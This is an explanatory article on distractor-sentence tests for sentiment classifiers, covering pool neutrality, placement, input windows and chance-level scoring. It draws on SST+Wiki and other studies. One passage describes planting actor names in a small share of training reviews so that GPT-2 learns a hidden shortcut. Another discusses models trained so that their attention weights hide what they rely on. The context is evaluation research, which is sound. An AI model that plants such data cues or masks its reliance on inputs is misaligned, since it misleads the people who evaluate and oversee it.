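# Distractor-sentence tests for sentiment models

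## What the test does and where it comes from

A distractor-sentence test checks sentiment classifiers, programs that sort texts by the attitude they express. The tester adds a sentence with no opinion in it to a movie review and keeps the review's label as the right answer. A classifier that goes by the review should therefore do about as well as before, while one that sees only the added sentence should do no better than guessing. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) built such a dataset from movie reviews and Wikipedia sentences in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They were studying whether a common way of explaining a model's decisions can be trusted, and their terms easily mislead readers who come to the dataset for the distractors.

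### Why accuracy does not show which words a model used

The simplest sentiment classifiers label a text as either positive or negative. Developers train a classifier on texts that people have labelled, then test it on labelled texts outside the training data. Accuracy is the share of those test texts it labels correctly. The chance level is the accuracy it could reach without any information about the label, which is 50% when the two labels are equally common.

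Many older systems scored text by adding a point for each positive word and subtracting one for each negative word. Stanford NLP's *Deeply Moving*, a web page about a collection of labelled movie reviews, includes a sentence that this method gets wrong: "This movie was actually neither that funny, nor super witty." The sentence is negative but contains two words of praise. A word-counter will still get a fair share of reviews right, because people who like a film tend to use approving words, so its accuracy would not show that it ignores word order.

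A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data without being what the task is about. If an actor appears mostly in films that reviewers liked, for example, a classifier may learn to treat the actor's name as a sign of a positive review. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) created this situation deliberately, using short extracts from movie reviews. They inserted names into 0.3% of the training reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on this data, and it scored 77% on test reviews that kept their original names.

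When Eshuijs and colleagues put the "bad" actor into positive reviews and the "good" actor into negative ones, accuracy fell by an average of 33 points. Nothing about the original 77% had looked suspicious. Accuracy dropped from 84% to 54% on positive reviews and from 70% to 33%, which is worse than chance, on negative ones. When the planted names were in 1% of the training data, the model got every review with a misleading name wrong.

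Pooled accuracy can also mislead people who compare models. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) ran the actor-name test on two classifiers built on the same small pretrained model. They trained one in the standard way and the other with invariant risk minimization, which penalises a model for relying on features whose link to the label varies from one part of the training data to another. The standard classifier had the higher accuracy over all test conditions pooled, 73.9% against 70.4%, but it relied much more on actors' names. It scored 87.0% when the actor's name agreed with the label, 75.9% on the untouched reviews and 57.4% when the name misled, while the other classifier scored 72.6%, 71.6% and 67.1%.

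To find out what a model uses, one has to change the input and see how the model's answers change. The actor-name experiments do this by adding a cue and checking whether the model relies on it. In a distractor-sentence test, the tester instead adds text that contains no cue, so any success the model has must come from the rest of the input.

### The three inputs

Take an invented review, "The jokes are stale and the ending is a cheat," with the label negative. For the distractor, the added text that should carry no information about the label, take a sentence about a lake. The test uses this material in three forms:

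- The review-only input is "The jokes are stale and the ending is a cheat."
- The full input is "The jokes are stale and the ending is a cheat. Vättern is the second largest lake in Sweden."
- The distractor-only input is "Vättern is the second largest lake in Sweden."

The correct label is "negative" in all three cases, even for the distractor-only input, where the size of a Swedish lake has no bearing on the quality of a film. This is useful because a two-label classifier has to output one label or the other, and nothing in the sentence can guide it. The tester draws distractors at random from a collection called the distractor pool, so the sentence about the lake could just as easily have been paired with a rave review.

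A single distractor-only input can't show whether the distractor gives away the label, because a guess is right half the time. Over many reviews, accuracy from guessing should average out to about 50%. If accuracy on distractor-only inputs is clearly higher, there is a leak, meaning some way to guess the label from the distractor. For example, the person who built the data may have given longer distractors to the positive reviews. A leak undermines the test because a good score on full inputs might then come partly from the distractors.

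### How the 2020 authors built SST+Wiki

Pruthi and colleagues took their reviews, each one sentence long, from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which Richard Socher and colleagues published in 2013. The treebank has 11,855 sentences from movie reviews, with sentiment labels for the sentences and the phrases inside them, 215,154 phrases in all. The 2020 dataset uses the binary version, which leaves out neutral sentences and labels the rest positive or negative.

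Pruthi and colleagues followed each review with one sentence drawn at random from a set of opening sentences of Wikipedia pages. They chose opening sentences because these tend to state facts and are usually neutral in sentiment. In the example they print, praise for a film's action, acting, dialogue and pace is followed directly by the first line of the article on Helen Reddy, the Australian singer, and the label stays positive. Review sentences account for 45.5% of the tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes), so the Wikipedia sentences make up slightly more than half of the text.

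The dataset, which Pruthi and colleagues call SST+Wiki, has 6,920 examples for training, 872 for validation (choosing between versions of a model during development) and 1,821 for the final test. The total is 9,613, but the body of their paper gives the number of reviews as 10,564. The smaller number is the one to use, because Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, reran the experiments on the released data and list 9,613 examples with the same three splits. They also give the balance of the two labels as 48 to 52.

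The original code and data that Pruthi and colleagues released online made it easy to train models on the full inputs, but the scripts had no function for deleting the review to produce the distractor-only inputs. Habacker and colleagues in Amsterdam had to write that step themselves.

### Why the review is the "impermissible" text

The 2020 paper defines a set of "impermissible" tokens for each dataset. For SST+Wiki, these are the words of the review. Most people would expect them to be the words of the Wikipedia sentence, since a sentiment classifier should ignore that sentence.

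The label makes sense given what Pruthi and colleagues wanted to show in 2020. Many language models compute attention weights, which add up to one and set how much each token contributes to a weighted average inside the model. People often take a high weight as a sign that the decision depends on that token, and a low weight as a sign that it does not. Pruthi and colleagues wanted to show that the second inference can fail. They designated some tokens as impermissible, added a penalty to the training objective for any attention weight on those tokens, and checked whether the model stayed accurate. If a task is impossible without certain tokens, and a model does it well with almost no attention on them, then the model is using those tokens despite their low weights.

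"Impermissible" has its everyday meaning in another of the paper's tasks, telling surgeons from other physicians by their short biographies. The impermissible tokens there are gender words like "she" and "Mr.", and an employer who screened applicants with such a model would have good reason to forbid their use. But the biographies are weaker evidence about attention, because removing the gender words lowered accuracy only from 96.4% to 93.8%. A model with high accuracy and low attention on those words might barely be using them. By contrast, a model can only guess in SST+Wiki without the review, so an accurate model must be using the review even if its attention weights there are low. BERT, the largest model in the study, kept its accuracy above 90% with almost no attention on the review.

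In SST+Wiki, "impermissible" means only that the training penalty pushes attention away from the text, not that the model should do without it. Habacker and colleagues define impermissible tokens as words a model should not use because they might introduce bias, which fits the gender words but makes no sense for the movie reviews. They state that every word of the SST sentence counts as impermissible, and suggest that future experiments mark only the review words with the strongest positive or negative sentiment.

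In the 2020 paper, the impermissible tokens are the words of the review. Models trained with those tokens deleted see only the Wikipedia sentence, so their accuracy is near 50%, as it should be. A reader who thinks the Wikipedia sentence is the impermissible part will conclude that the models cannot classify plain reviews. The same reader will take low attention on impermissible tokens, together with high accuracy, as proof that a model has learned to ignore irrelevant text.

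### Two questions for one test

Testers can use the same material to check whether the model uses the review at all and whether the distractor disturbs the model. If accuracy is at chance on distractor-only inputs and well above chance on full inputs, the difference has to come from the review. To check for disturbance, testers need the drop, which is accuracy on review-only inputs minus accuracy on full inputs, for the same model and reviews.

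A classifier's accuracy on reviews alone doesn't determine how much a distractor will affect it. Suppose a classifier scores 90% on review-only inputs and 75% on full inputs. It uses the review, but the distractor lowers its accuracy by 15 points. Another classifier scores 60% on both, so its drop is zero, but it is less accurate than the first on both kinds of input. A program that guesses at random also has a drop of about zero, so the drop means little without the two accuracies.

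Pruthi and colleagues needed to know only which text their models used. They trained and tested models on full inputs and on distractor-only inputs, but they report no review-only score for the same models. Their results therefore can't show whether adding the distractor lowers accuracy, and high accuracy on SST+Wiki doesn't measure how well a model resists distraction. A model trained on thousands of examples in which a Wikipedia sentence always comes second may also have learned to skip that sentence.

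Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, tested Laya, a public model that picks an answer from a list of options in a single pass over the text. As released, Laya takes in at most 512 tokens, including the question, and cuts off the rest without warning. The researchers took 177 short texts from five tasks, including 36 for sentiment, placed each one somewhere inside a longer stretch of distractor text, and kept its label.

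When the text to be judged lay entirely past the cutoff, Laya in effect received only distractor text. Its accuracy was 26.4%, against 27.0% for uniform guessing. Chance is below 50% because most of the tasks have more than two options, and one has twelve. When the text came at the start, accuracy was 60%, so the model does use it. With 100 tokens of office boilerplate in front, accuracy fell to 38%, even though the text still came before the cutoff.

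The 22 points are the difference between scores on full inputs with the distractor in different places. Measuring a true drop would require the score on the short texts alone. The figures also pool all five tasks. Khan and T caution that the amount of distraction may be different with real documents, because a language model wrote the test texts and they used a program to assemble the long documents. Even so, the experiment shows that the model depends on the text it is supposed to judge, yet loses most of its advantage over guessing when a few lines of irrelevant material come before that text.

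The table gives the expected score on each input for a classifier that can do the task and is unaffected by the distractor.

| Input | Expected score | What a departure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Review-only | The model's usual accuracy on reviews, well above chance | Near chance: the model cannot do the task, and a small drop means nothing |
| Full | About the same as on review-only inputs | Lower: the distractor disturbs the model. At chance: the model makes no effective use of the review in this form, perhaps because the review lies beyond the input limit |
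| Distractor-only | The chance level, 50% for two equally common labels | Clearly above chance: a leak |

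## Choosing and placing the distractor text

Building a set of test items takes six steps:

1. Pick a distractor pool.
2. Check that its sentences are neutral.
3. Assign the distractors to the reviews at random.
4. Fix the length of the distractors and their position in the input.
5. If the model will also train on distractors, keep the training and test pools apart.
6. Confirm that every full input fits the model's window, the number of tokens it can take in.

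Checking neutrality is the hardest step because "neutral" can mean three things. A sentence is neutral to readers if they find no opinion in it. It is neutral to the model if the model favours neither label when given the sentence alone. It is independent of the label if it is as likely to accompany a positive review as a negative one. A sentence can have any one of these properties without the others.

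### Three kinds of neutrality

Pruthi and colleagues assumed that readers would find the opening sentences of Wikipedia pages neutral, but they report no ratings to confirm this. They are probably right about most pages, but Wikipedia also covers massacres and prize-winners. A sentence saying that a ferry sank with everyone aboard is factual, but few readers would call it neutral.

To check that the distractor sentences are neutral, at least two people label each one as positive, negative or neither without seeing the review, and the tester keeps only the sentences that all of them label "neither". If the pool has thousands of sentences, labeling a random sample gives an estimate of how many carry sentiment.

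Testers should also be careful with distractor sentences taken from other tasks, because they may express sentiment. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put "Computers are useful" in front of questions about capital cities. The sentence is irrelevant to those questions, but in a sentiment test it is mild praise.

A model may classify a sentence as positive or negative even if it is rated neutral. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave sentiment models short factual sentences such as "The company is Australian" and "That is a private aircraft." Two of the models, BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, had been trained on the binary Stanford Sentiment Treebank and scored above 92% on it. For these two, the researchers counted an answer as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. BERT failed on 94.6% of the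 neutral sentences and RoBERTa on 81.8%, while three commercial services failed on 0% to 7.6%.

This is probably because binary training data contains no neutral examples, so the model isn't trained to stay near the middle. These models are old, but the same would apply to any classifier trained on only two labels.

A model's label for a sentence can differ greatly from a reader's judgement. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a sentence about the New York subway that a sentiment classifier labelled negative, although it says that riders avoid traffic and that the trains are faster than buses. They attribute the error to the training data, where the phrase "New York Subway" often occurred in texts with a negative label. The sentence is not perfectly neutral, but its mention of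 "benefits" should have made a positive label more likely.

Wang and colleagues' other example is a review that calls Spielberg a great spinner of a yarn but says that this time he "just didn't do it for me." The classifier labeled the review positive. When they replaced "Spielberg" with "Lee" or "Scott", the prediction changed to negative, so the classifier had been treating the director's name as a sign of positive sentiment.

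Wang and colleagues also searched the treebank for words that act as shortcuts, and people checked the results. The list includes "sitcom", "longest" and "seal", which could all easily appear in the first sentence of an encyclopedia article.

Testers can check whether the distractors are neutral to a model by running each one through it alone and recording the probability of "positive". The range that Ribeiro and colleagues used is a convenient threshold. Whether to remove sentences outside that range depends on what the tester wants to know. Removing them shows whether the model gets worse even when the added text doesn't push it either way. But it also removes the sentences most likely to disturb the model, so the resulting score overestimates how well the model handles ordinary text. And if each model's pool is screened by its own scores, the models are no longer tested on the same sentences.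 Comparisons between models work better with one shared pool, reported with the scores each model gives the distractors.

Random assignment makes the distractor independent of the label, even if the model classifies most distractors as negative. Suppose a model given only the distractors classifies 80% of them as negative, and half the reviews are negative. It will be right on 80% of the negative reviews and 20% of the positive ones, which averages to 50%, or chance. The same sentences may still shift its predictions on full inputs towards "negative", so chance accuracy on the distractors alone doesn't prove that they are harmless.

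In a small test set, random assignment can still be unbalanced by chance. Using every distractor twice, once with a positive review and once with a negative one, makes the balance exact. Khan and T gave each test item its own seeded shuffle, a random order that anyone can reproduce from a stored number.

### Asking a language model for neutral text

A language model can produce any number of distractors, for example by rewriting real reviews without the opinions. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, tested this method on 2,000 Amazon reviews of books, cameras and other products. They told GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral 7B to make each review completely neutral and keep all other information. Then they trained a new classifier to predict the original sentiment from the rewritten reviews. If the rewriting had removed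 all trace of that sentiment, the classifier would have scored about 50%.

The classifier scored 88.5% on the original reviews and 82.4% after GPT-4 rewrote them using a prompt with three worked examples. A two-stage prompt worked best, lowering the score to 75.7%. GPT-4 first listed the passages that carried sentiment, then rewrote the review without them. The same procedure with Mistral 7B lowered the score to 84.1%. Three people who followed the two stages by hand on 152 reviews lowered it to 80.0%, with a wide margin of error.

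Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues suggest that sentiment and content may be only partly separable in such texts. This seems right, because someone who hated a camera will mention that the battery died after an hour, and that fact remains when the adjectives are gone. A method that works on a review's numerical representation instead of its words did lower the classifier's score to 52.4%, but it produces no sentence that a tester could paste into an input.

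These models date from early 2024, and current ones may do better, but two papers from 2026 still give reasons for caution. *An Exploratory Evaluation of LLM-Assisted Rewriting of Moderate-Complexity Financial Sentences* (2026) compares several prompts for GPT and Qwen models, using a financial sentiment classifier to check the rewrites. Under every prompt, positive and negative sentences kept their sentiment more reliably than neutral ones did, though this may be partly because the classifier handles neutral text less well. A filter for meaning, sentiment and grammatical analysis kept only 38% to 72% of the rewrites, depending on the model and prompt, so a tester who plans to filter should generate more sentences than the test needs.

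*DSIPA* (2026) describes a detector for machine-written text. It works because such text largely keeps its emotional pattern when a model rewrites it in a neutral tone, while human text changes more. So if a generated distractor is slightly warm in tone, asking for a more neutral version may not help much.

Asking for new factual sentences on an unrelated subject is safer than rewriting reviews, because such sentences have no opinion to remove. They still need to be checked like any other pool. If rewritten reviews are the only option, they need to be attached to other reviews at random, because a neutralised review would still contain traces of its original's label and would leak it if attached to that original.

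### When "neutral" is one of the answers

When the only labels are "positive" and "negative", a neutral sentence supports neither, so adding a fact about a lake to a bad review doesn't change the correct label from "negative".

Adding "neutral" as a third label changes this. The sentence about the lake is now a good example of "neutral", while the rest of the input deserves "negative", so a model that answers "neutral" may simply have judged the text as a whole.

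Khan and T ran into this problem when they surrounded positive and negative texts with neutral ones from the same three-label task. A version of Laya that they had trained further on short texts labelled every positive and negative text correctly when nothing was added. With 300 tokens of neutral text added, its accuracy fell to 45%, and Khan and T conclude that the neutral text pulled it away from the right answer. The released version's accuracy fell only to 84%, so the size of the effect varies between models.

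Overall accuracy can hide the effect of neutral distractors, because they help the model with neutral reviews. Suppose a model is tested on 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral reviews, and labels 80 of each correctly. With the distractors added, it switches 15 correct answers to "neutral" in both the positive and negative groups, but labels all 100 neutral reviews correctly. Overall accuracy falls only from 80% to 76.7%, while accuracy on both positive and negative reviews falls from 80% to 65%.

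The neutral class is also where models and people agree least. In *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), two people labelled the sentiment of 279 app reviews from the text alone, for comparison with a RoBERTa classifier. The classifier labelled 89 reviews neutral, while the people labelled only 41 neutral. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels for a class that are right with the share of that class it finds, was 0.54 for neutral reviews and above 0.8 for the other two classes.

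The simplest remedy is to leave out the neutral reviews and the neutral option, as the binary treebank does. With a prompted language model, the tester can instead ask, "What does this text say about the film?" A fact about a lake is then irrelevant to all three answers. A classifier with fixed labels can't be given this instruction, so a tester who must keep the neutral label should report the drop for each label separately.

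### Comparing the pools

Random words are the crudest choice. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, made such distractors for beer and hotel reviews by drawing words from the task's vocabulary with equal probability. The resulting text is meaningless as a sentence and can be any length, so it is a useful control for the effect of extra tokens alone. But the vocabulary of a review task includes words like "horrible", and a rare insult is as likely to be drawn as "the", so a tester should remove opinion words first. Even then, the text is unlike anything the model will receive in use.

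Encyclopedic sentences are grammatical and practically unlimited, so no sentence has to appear in more than a few items. They also allow comparison with earlier work, since both Pruthi and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used them. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, random words and Wikipedia sentences each lowered scores by only about 1 to 2 points.

A weakness of Wikipedia sentences is that they are full of names, which can change a model's predictions. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets about airlines, BERT's predictions changed in 7.6% of cases and RoBERTa's in 6.4%, although the swaps should not affect the sentiment. For movie reviews, it makes sense to drop pages about films, actors and directors. Kukreja and colleagues similarly rejected any of their longer Wikipedia passages that contained the answer, the subject of the question or words close in meaning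 to the answer. A sentiment test can reject sentences that contain words of praise or blame, or names that occur in the reviews.

Khan and T wrote 62 sentences of office boilerplate about room bookings, badge rules and expense forms. These sentences resemble the notices and signatures that surround real messages, so they suit tests of models that will process email or support tickets. They contain few names, and people can rate the whole pool in one sitting. But because the pool is small, the same sentences recur throughout the test, and a model's odd reaction to one of them affects many items. Some of the sentences are also instructions to the reader, which a prompted language model might take as addressed to it.

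On-topic neutral sentences, such as "The film runs for three hours and takes place in Prague," are closest to what real reviews contain, because reviewers also summarise plots and list the cast. They make the hardest test of the four types, but they are also the hardest to keep neutral. If the example follows a complaint about the film's pace, the three-hour running time reads as part of the complaint. People should therefore label the full input to confirm that the review's original label still holds.

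A distractor about a different subject can still affect a model if it shares vocabulary with the task. Chen and colleagues studied a model that selects words from a text and then classifies the text using only those words. They trained it to judge the cleanliness of hotels, then inserted sentences about a car into the text. When the car was "dirty" or "clean", the model selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. When the car was "old" or "new", it still selected the adjective half the time.

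Chen and colleagues also inserted sentences with the opposite sentiment, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive beer review. These did far more damage, but they don't count as distractors here because they express an opinion and their wording depends on the label.

Filtered encyclopedic sentences are the best default for a two-label test of movie reviews. On-topic neutral sentences are worth adding as a separate condition if the model will read long reviews that digress.

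### Random, fixed or most damaging

Once the pool is ready, the tester needs a rule for pairing its sentences with reviews. If the sentences are chosen at random, the score estimates how the model does with a typical sentence from the pool. This estimate depends partly on which sentences are drawn, and repeating the test with other seeds will show how much it varies.

Under fixed selection, every review gets the same distractor sentence. This is convenient for studying single cases because differences between reviews can't come from differences between distractors. But the result may depend on that one sentence. A tester who picked the subway example would be measuring how negatively one classifier scores mentions of the subway. Distractor-only inputs are also useless here because they are all identical. A model that gives them all the same label has an accuracy equal to that label's share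 of the reviews.

For most-damaging selection, the tester runs each review with every sentence in the pool and keeps the one that damages the right answer most. Kukreja and colleagues use this rule by default, and they repeated their analysis with random selection, one fixed sentence, and the sentence of median damage. The broad pattern stayed the same, but the size of the damage depended on the rule.

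A most-damaging score is a worst case that gets worse as the pool of sentences grows, so it means little without the size of the pool. Suppose each sentence has a 3% chance of flipping the model's answer on a given review. With random selection, the flip rate (the share of reviews whose predicted label changes when the distractor is added) is 3%. With the most damaging of 10 sentences, it is 1 − 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or 26%, if the flips are independent, and with 62 sentences it is 85%. In practice the true figure would be lower, because the same reviews tend to flip whichever sentence is added.

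Choosing the most damaging distractor for each review also undoes the random assignment. The most damaging sentence is usually one the model classifies as negative if the review is positive, and as positive if the review is negative. The distractor therefore depends on the label, and the model's accuracy on distractor-only inputs will tend to fall below 50%. This selection rule is suitable for measuring worst-case performance, but not for a test that needs the distractor to carry no information about the label.

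### Length, position and separate pools

If one pool has longer sentences than another, comparing them mixes the effects of content and length. Khan and T avoided this by adding the same amounts, 100, 300 or 800 tokens, from each pool. For single sentences, a narrow range of lengths is enough, such as the 8 to 18 words that Kukreja and colleagues allowed. Reporting the review's share of the input also helps, since a 15-word distractor is a small addition to a full-page review but more than half the text when the review is one line.

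Chen and colleagues tested the distractor at the beginning and, as in SST+Wiki, at the end, then averaged the scores. Using both positions is better than using one, but the scores should stay separate because position can matter a great deal, as the loss with office text before the evidence showed. The join should fall between sentences, though the effect may be small. Khan and T sometimes cut into the middle of a boilerplate sentence, and moving the join to the next sentence boundary raised accuracy by only about 2 points, which was within the noise.

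Whether the model has trained on distractors changes what the test measures. Chen and colleagues added them only at test time, so their models had not seen them before. If the same distractors appear in training and testing, a model trained to ignore them may do so by recognising the specific sentences. Khan and T therefore used different sentences for training and testing. In most of their experiments, however, both sets were office boilerplate, and they warn that the largest gains from training come from this familiar kind of text. Using a kind of distractor in the test that never appears in training is a stricter separation.

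Training a model on one kind of distractor can also make it more resistant to another. Chen and colleagues trained one of their models to leave out random Wikipedia sentences, then tested it on a fact-checking task with sentences written to mislead it. The misleading sentences lowered the model's score by 5.2 points before this training and by 0.6 points afterwards. A report of test results should therefore state whether the model has trained on distractors of any kind.

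### Fitting the window

The review and the distractor share the input window with the question and its answer options. In Laya, the three-label sentiment question and its options use 26 of the 512 tokens, and one more token closes the input, which leaves 485 for the text. If the options have long descriptions, the question and options can use up to 192 tokens, leaving as few as 319 for the text.

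Khan and T found about 1.3 tokens per English word in their material, so 485 tokens are enough for roughly 370 words. This ratio is only a guide, and the tester should get the actual count from the model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The tester should check the longest input rather than an average one. The model's answers won't reveal a cut, because the released model's average confidence was 0.57 whether or not the cut had removed the decisive text. If an input is too long, the tester should shorten the distractor, because the software may otherwise cut the review when it comes last.

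### One item from review to finished input

This example uses the invented review from earlier, "The jokes are stale and the ending is a cheat," which is labeled negative. The task has two labels, and the pool contains encyclopedic sentences of 8 to 18 words. Three candidates show how the checks work; the model scores are invented.

- "The Vasa is a Swedish warship that sank on its maiden voyage in 1628." One of two raters calls it negative, so it goes.
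- "The Danube is the second longest river in Europe." Both raters find no opinion in it, but the classifier gives it a probability of 0.85 for "positive". The tester has decided to screen on model scores, so this goes too.
- "Vättern is the second largest lake in Sweden." Both raters find no opinion in it, and the classifier gives it 0.61, inside the range from one third to two thirds. It stays.

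A seeded shuffle then assigns the lake sentence to this review and to one positive review. The review has 11 tokens and the distractor has 9, counting each word and punctuation mark as one token. A model's tokenizer will probably split "Vättern" into several pieces. At 1.3 tokens per word, the 18 words in the two texts come to about 23 tokens, far below any limit mentioned above.

| Part of the record | Content |
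|---|---|
| Review | The jokes are stale and the ending is a cheat. |
| Label | Negative |
| Distractor | Vättern is the second largest lake in Sweden. |
| Position | After the review, at a sentence boundary |
| Length | 11 + 9 = 20 tokens, of which the review makes up 55% |
| Selection | Random, with the seed stored |
| Model's score for the distractor alone | 0.61 for "positive" |

Storing the review and the distractor as separate fields lets a script produce all three inputs from one record, without having to cut the review out of a finished text.

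## Scoring the distractor alone: the chance level and scores above it

A classifier given only the sentence about Vättern still outputs a label, and over a whole test set many of those labels will be right. If there is no leak, the expected score depends only on how often the classifier gives each label and how common each label is among the reviews.

### Deriving the chance level

Call the distractor D, the label of the review Y, and the classifier's answer g(D). The rule g can be anything from a coin flip to the best language model, as long as the distractor is its only input. If D is independent of Y, knowing the distractor doesn't change the odds of either label. The answer is then independent of the label as well, because it depends on nothing but the distractor. So the share of items that are positive and also get the answer "positive" is the product of the two separate shares, and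 the same goes for "negative":

P(g = Y) = P(g = positive) × P(Y = positive) + P(g = negative) × P(Y = negative)

With more than two labels, the sum has one product for each label.

When half the reviews are positive, the chance level is exactly 1/2, whatever rule produces the answers. The chance level is the sum, over the two labels, of the label's share of the reviews times its share of the answers. Both review shares are 1/2, and the two answer shares add up to one.

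When some labels are more common than others, the formula gives a weighted average of the label shares. An average can't exceed its largest value, so no rule can score higher than the share of the most common label. If 60% of the reviews are positive, always answering "positive" scores 60%, always answering "negative" scores 40%, and giving each answer half the time scores 50%.

Testers who want a fixed reference point can use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive reviews and the accuracy on negative ones. Its chance level is 50% for two labels and one third for three, however common each label is.

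### When a model gives almost the same answer every time

Khan and T gave Laya documents with nothing in them to judge. Each consisted of 300 to 1,800 tokens of office boilerplate, and they raised the input limit so that all of it fitted. They scored the answers against the labels of the texts that would normally have been in the documents. These are the results for the four questions with a fixed number of options:

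| Question | Uniform guessing | Share of the commonest label | Share of Laya's most frequent answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 3 options | 33% | 41.7% | 90.7% | 25% |
| Hardware failure, 5 options | 20% | 25.0% | 98.1% | 25% |
| Urgency, 3 options | 33% | 47.2% | 71.3% | 39% |
| Topic, 12 options | 8% | 16.7% | 74.1% | 3% |

On sentiment, Laya gave the same answer for 90.7% of the documents and scored 25%, which is worse than uniform guessing. When a model's answer hardly varies, its score is roughly the share of documents with that label, and here the label wasn't common. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the boilerplate misled Laya.

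Always giving the most common label would have scored 47.2% on urgency, so a model could score 39% without any information. Because 39% is above uniform guessing, a tester who used uniform guessing as the chance level could mistake the score for a leak.

Averaging over questions hides these differences. Laya's pooled accuracy on texts past the cutoff was close to uniform guessing, but its accuracy was below uniform guessing on sentiment (21%) and topics (4%) and above it on urgency (42%).

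With three sentiment labels, a model that answers "neutral" to every paragraph about badge rules will get a score equal to the share of reviews labelled neutral. Since "neutral" is a sensible answer to such a paragraph, a low score may come from sensible answers. A distractor-only score is much easier to interpret if the tester also reports how often the model gave each answer and how common each label was.

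### What a score on full inputs then proves

If there is no leak and a model scores clearly above the chance level on full inputs, its answers must depend on the review. If they depended only on the distractors, the formula would apply and the model couldn't have scored that high.

A model's accuracy on full inputs sets a minimum for how often it disagrees with any rule that uses only the distractor. With balanced labels, such a rule scores 50%. If the model scores 90%, the 40-point difference must come from inputs where the two disagree, because they are both right or both wrong whenever they give the same answer. They therefore disagree on at least 40% of the inputs.

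This argument still holds if the distractors leak a little information about the label. If the best possible distractor-only rule scored 55%, a model that scored 90% on full inputs would still have to give a different answer from the rule on at least 35% of those inputs. But a tester never knows what the best possible rule would score, only what some particular model scored.

When some labels are more common than others, the baseline is the score a model would get by always giving the most common one. In the Laya study, doing this for each question would have scored 35.6% overall. Laya scored 60%, far above that baseline, when the decisive text came at the start. After 100 tokens of boilerplate, it scored 38%, which is less than three points above the baseline and so is weak evidence on its own that the model was still using the text.

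The argument also applies to any property of the review. A model that relies on the review's length or an actor's name still depends on the review, so it would pass.

### How close to 50% is close enough

Even without a leak, the score on a finite test set will rarely be exactly 50%. With balanced labels and n items, about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 × √(0.25/n) of 50%. For the 1,821 test items of SST+Wiki, this margin is 2.3 percentage points, which gives a range of 47.7% to 52.3%, or about 869 to 952 correct answers. For the 872 validation items, the margin is 3.3 points. A margin of one point would require about 9,600 items.

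The distractor-only score depends partly on chance because distractors are paired with labels at random. A model may call a sentence "positive" when the draw happens to have put that sentence next to a positive review. New pairings therefore give new information, and they are easy to produce. Drawing five distractors for each of the 1,821 reviews gives 9,105 distractor-only inputs and a margin of error of almost exactly one percentage point.

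Repeating a test on the same items doesn't help in the same way. Khan and T point out that they calculated their confidence intervals as if every request were independent, which overstates precision when the same text appears at several positions.

The formula for the margin assumes that the model uses both answers about equally. Chance accuracy varies less if the model strongly favours one answer, and doesn't vary at all on a given test set if the model always gives the same answer. To find the right range for any model, the tester can keep the model's answers fixed, shuffle the labels among the items a few thousand times, and record the accuracy each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give an accuracy at least as high as the real labels do, the result is worth investigating.

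### The scores on SST+Wiki

Pruthi et al. and Habacker et al. both scored three kinds of model on the Wikipedia sentences alone. The embedding model takes a weighted average of word vectors, which discards word order. The BiLSTM processes the text word by word in both directions, and BERT is a much larger pretrained model. Habacker et al. ran the original code and wrote their own version of the BERT classifier.

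| Model | Pruthi and colleagues (2020) | Habacker and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 48.9% | 49.3% |
| BiLSTM | 49.1% | 48.9% |
| BERT, original code | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| BERT, reimplemented | not applicable | 52.8% |

Six of the seven scores are between 47.7% and 52.3%. The seventh, from the reimplemented BERT, is 52.8%, or about 51 more correct answers than half the test set.

A single score would land at least this far from 50% by chance, in either direction, about once in 60 tries. If the seven scores are independent, the probability that at least one does so is about 11%, which is unusual but not alarming.

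However, 52.8% is a mean over five training runs with different random seeds, which makes it harder to dismiss. All five runs used the same test items. If the five models tend to call the same sentences positive, they will be right by chance on the same items, and the mean is as uncertain as a single run, with a margin of 2.3 points. If their guesses are unrelated, the margin shrinks to about 1.0. The score is outside the chance range in both cases. Habacker and colleagues give no spread over the seeds for these scores. The five separate results would help to show which case applies.

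The binary test split in general use has 909 positive and 912 negative reviews, so a constant answer can score at most 50.1% on it, and unequal labels can't explain a higher score. The counts for the rest of the dataset are less conclusive. Potts (2022), in a Stanford course notebook on the treebank, counts 3,610 positive and 3,310 negative reviews in the training data, and 444 and 428 in the validation data. Given the balance of 48 to 52 for the whole dataset, these figures show only that between 49% and 54.5% of the test set is positive.

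Habacker and colleagues think their reimplementation's SST+Wiki scores probably differ from the original code's because of slightly different training settings. That can explain differences on full inputs, where a model may learn the task more or less well, but not a distractor-only score above chance, because without a leak the distractor contains nothing about the label to learn.

A leak in the dataset is unlikely, because it should also have raised BERT's scores with the original code, which were 50.4% and 50.2%. If there is a leak, it is probably in how the reimplementation prepares its inputs. The reimplemented BERT scores about 91% on full inputs, so leaving the whole review in place in about 7% of the items would be enough to raise the score from 50% to 52.8%.

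The high score may be due to chance or a small fault in the code, and the published figures don't show which. Rebuilding the test set with the same script but newly drawn distractors would distinguish them, because only a fault in the script should raise the score again. The cause matters little for the 2021 reproduction as a whole, since 91% is far above 52.8%.

### Retraining, or testing a model that is already trained

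A tester can get a distractor-only score by training a new model on distractors alone, or by taking a model trained on full inputs and removing the review at test time. Training a new model is the better way to look for leaks, because that model has only the distractors to learn from and will pick up any cue it can learn from that amount of data.

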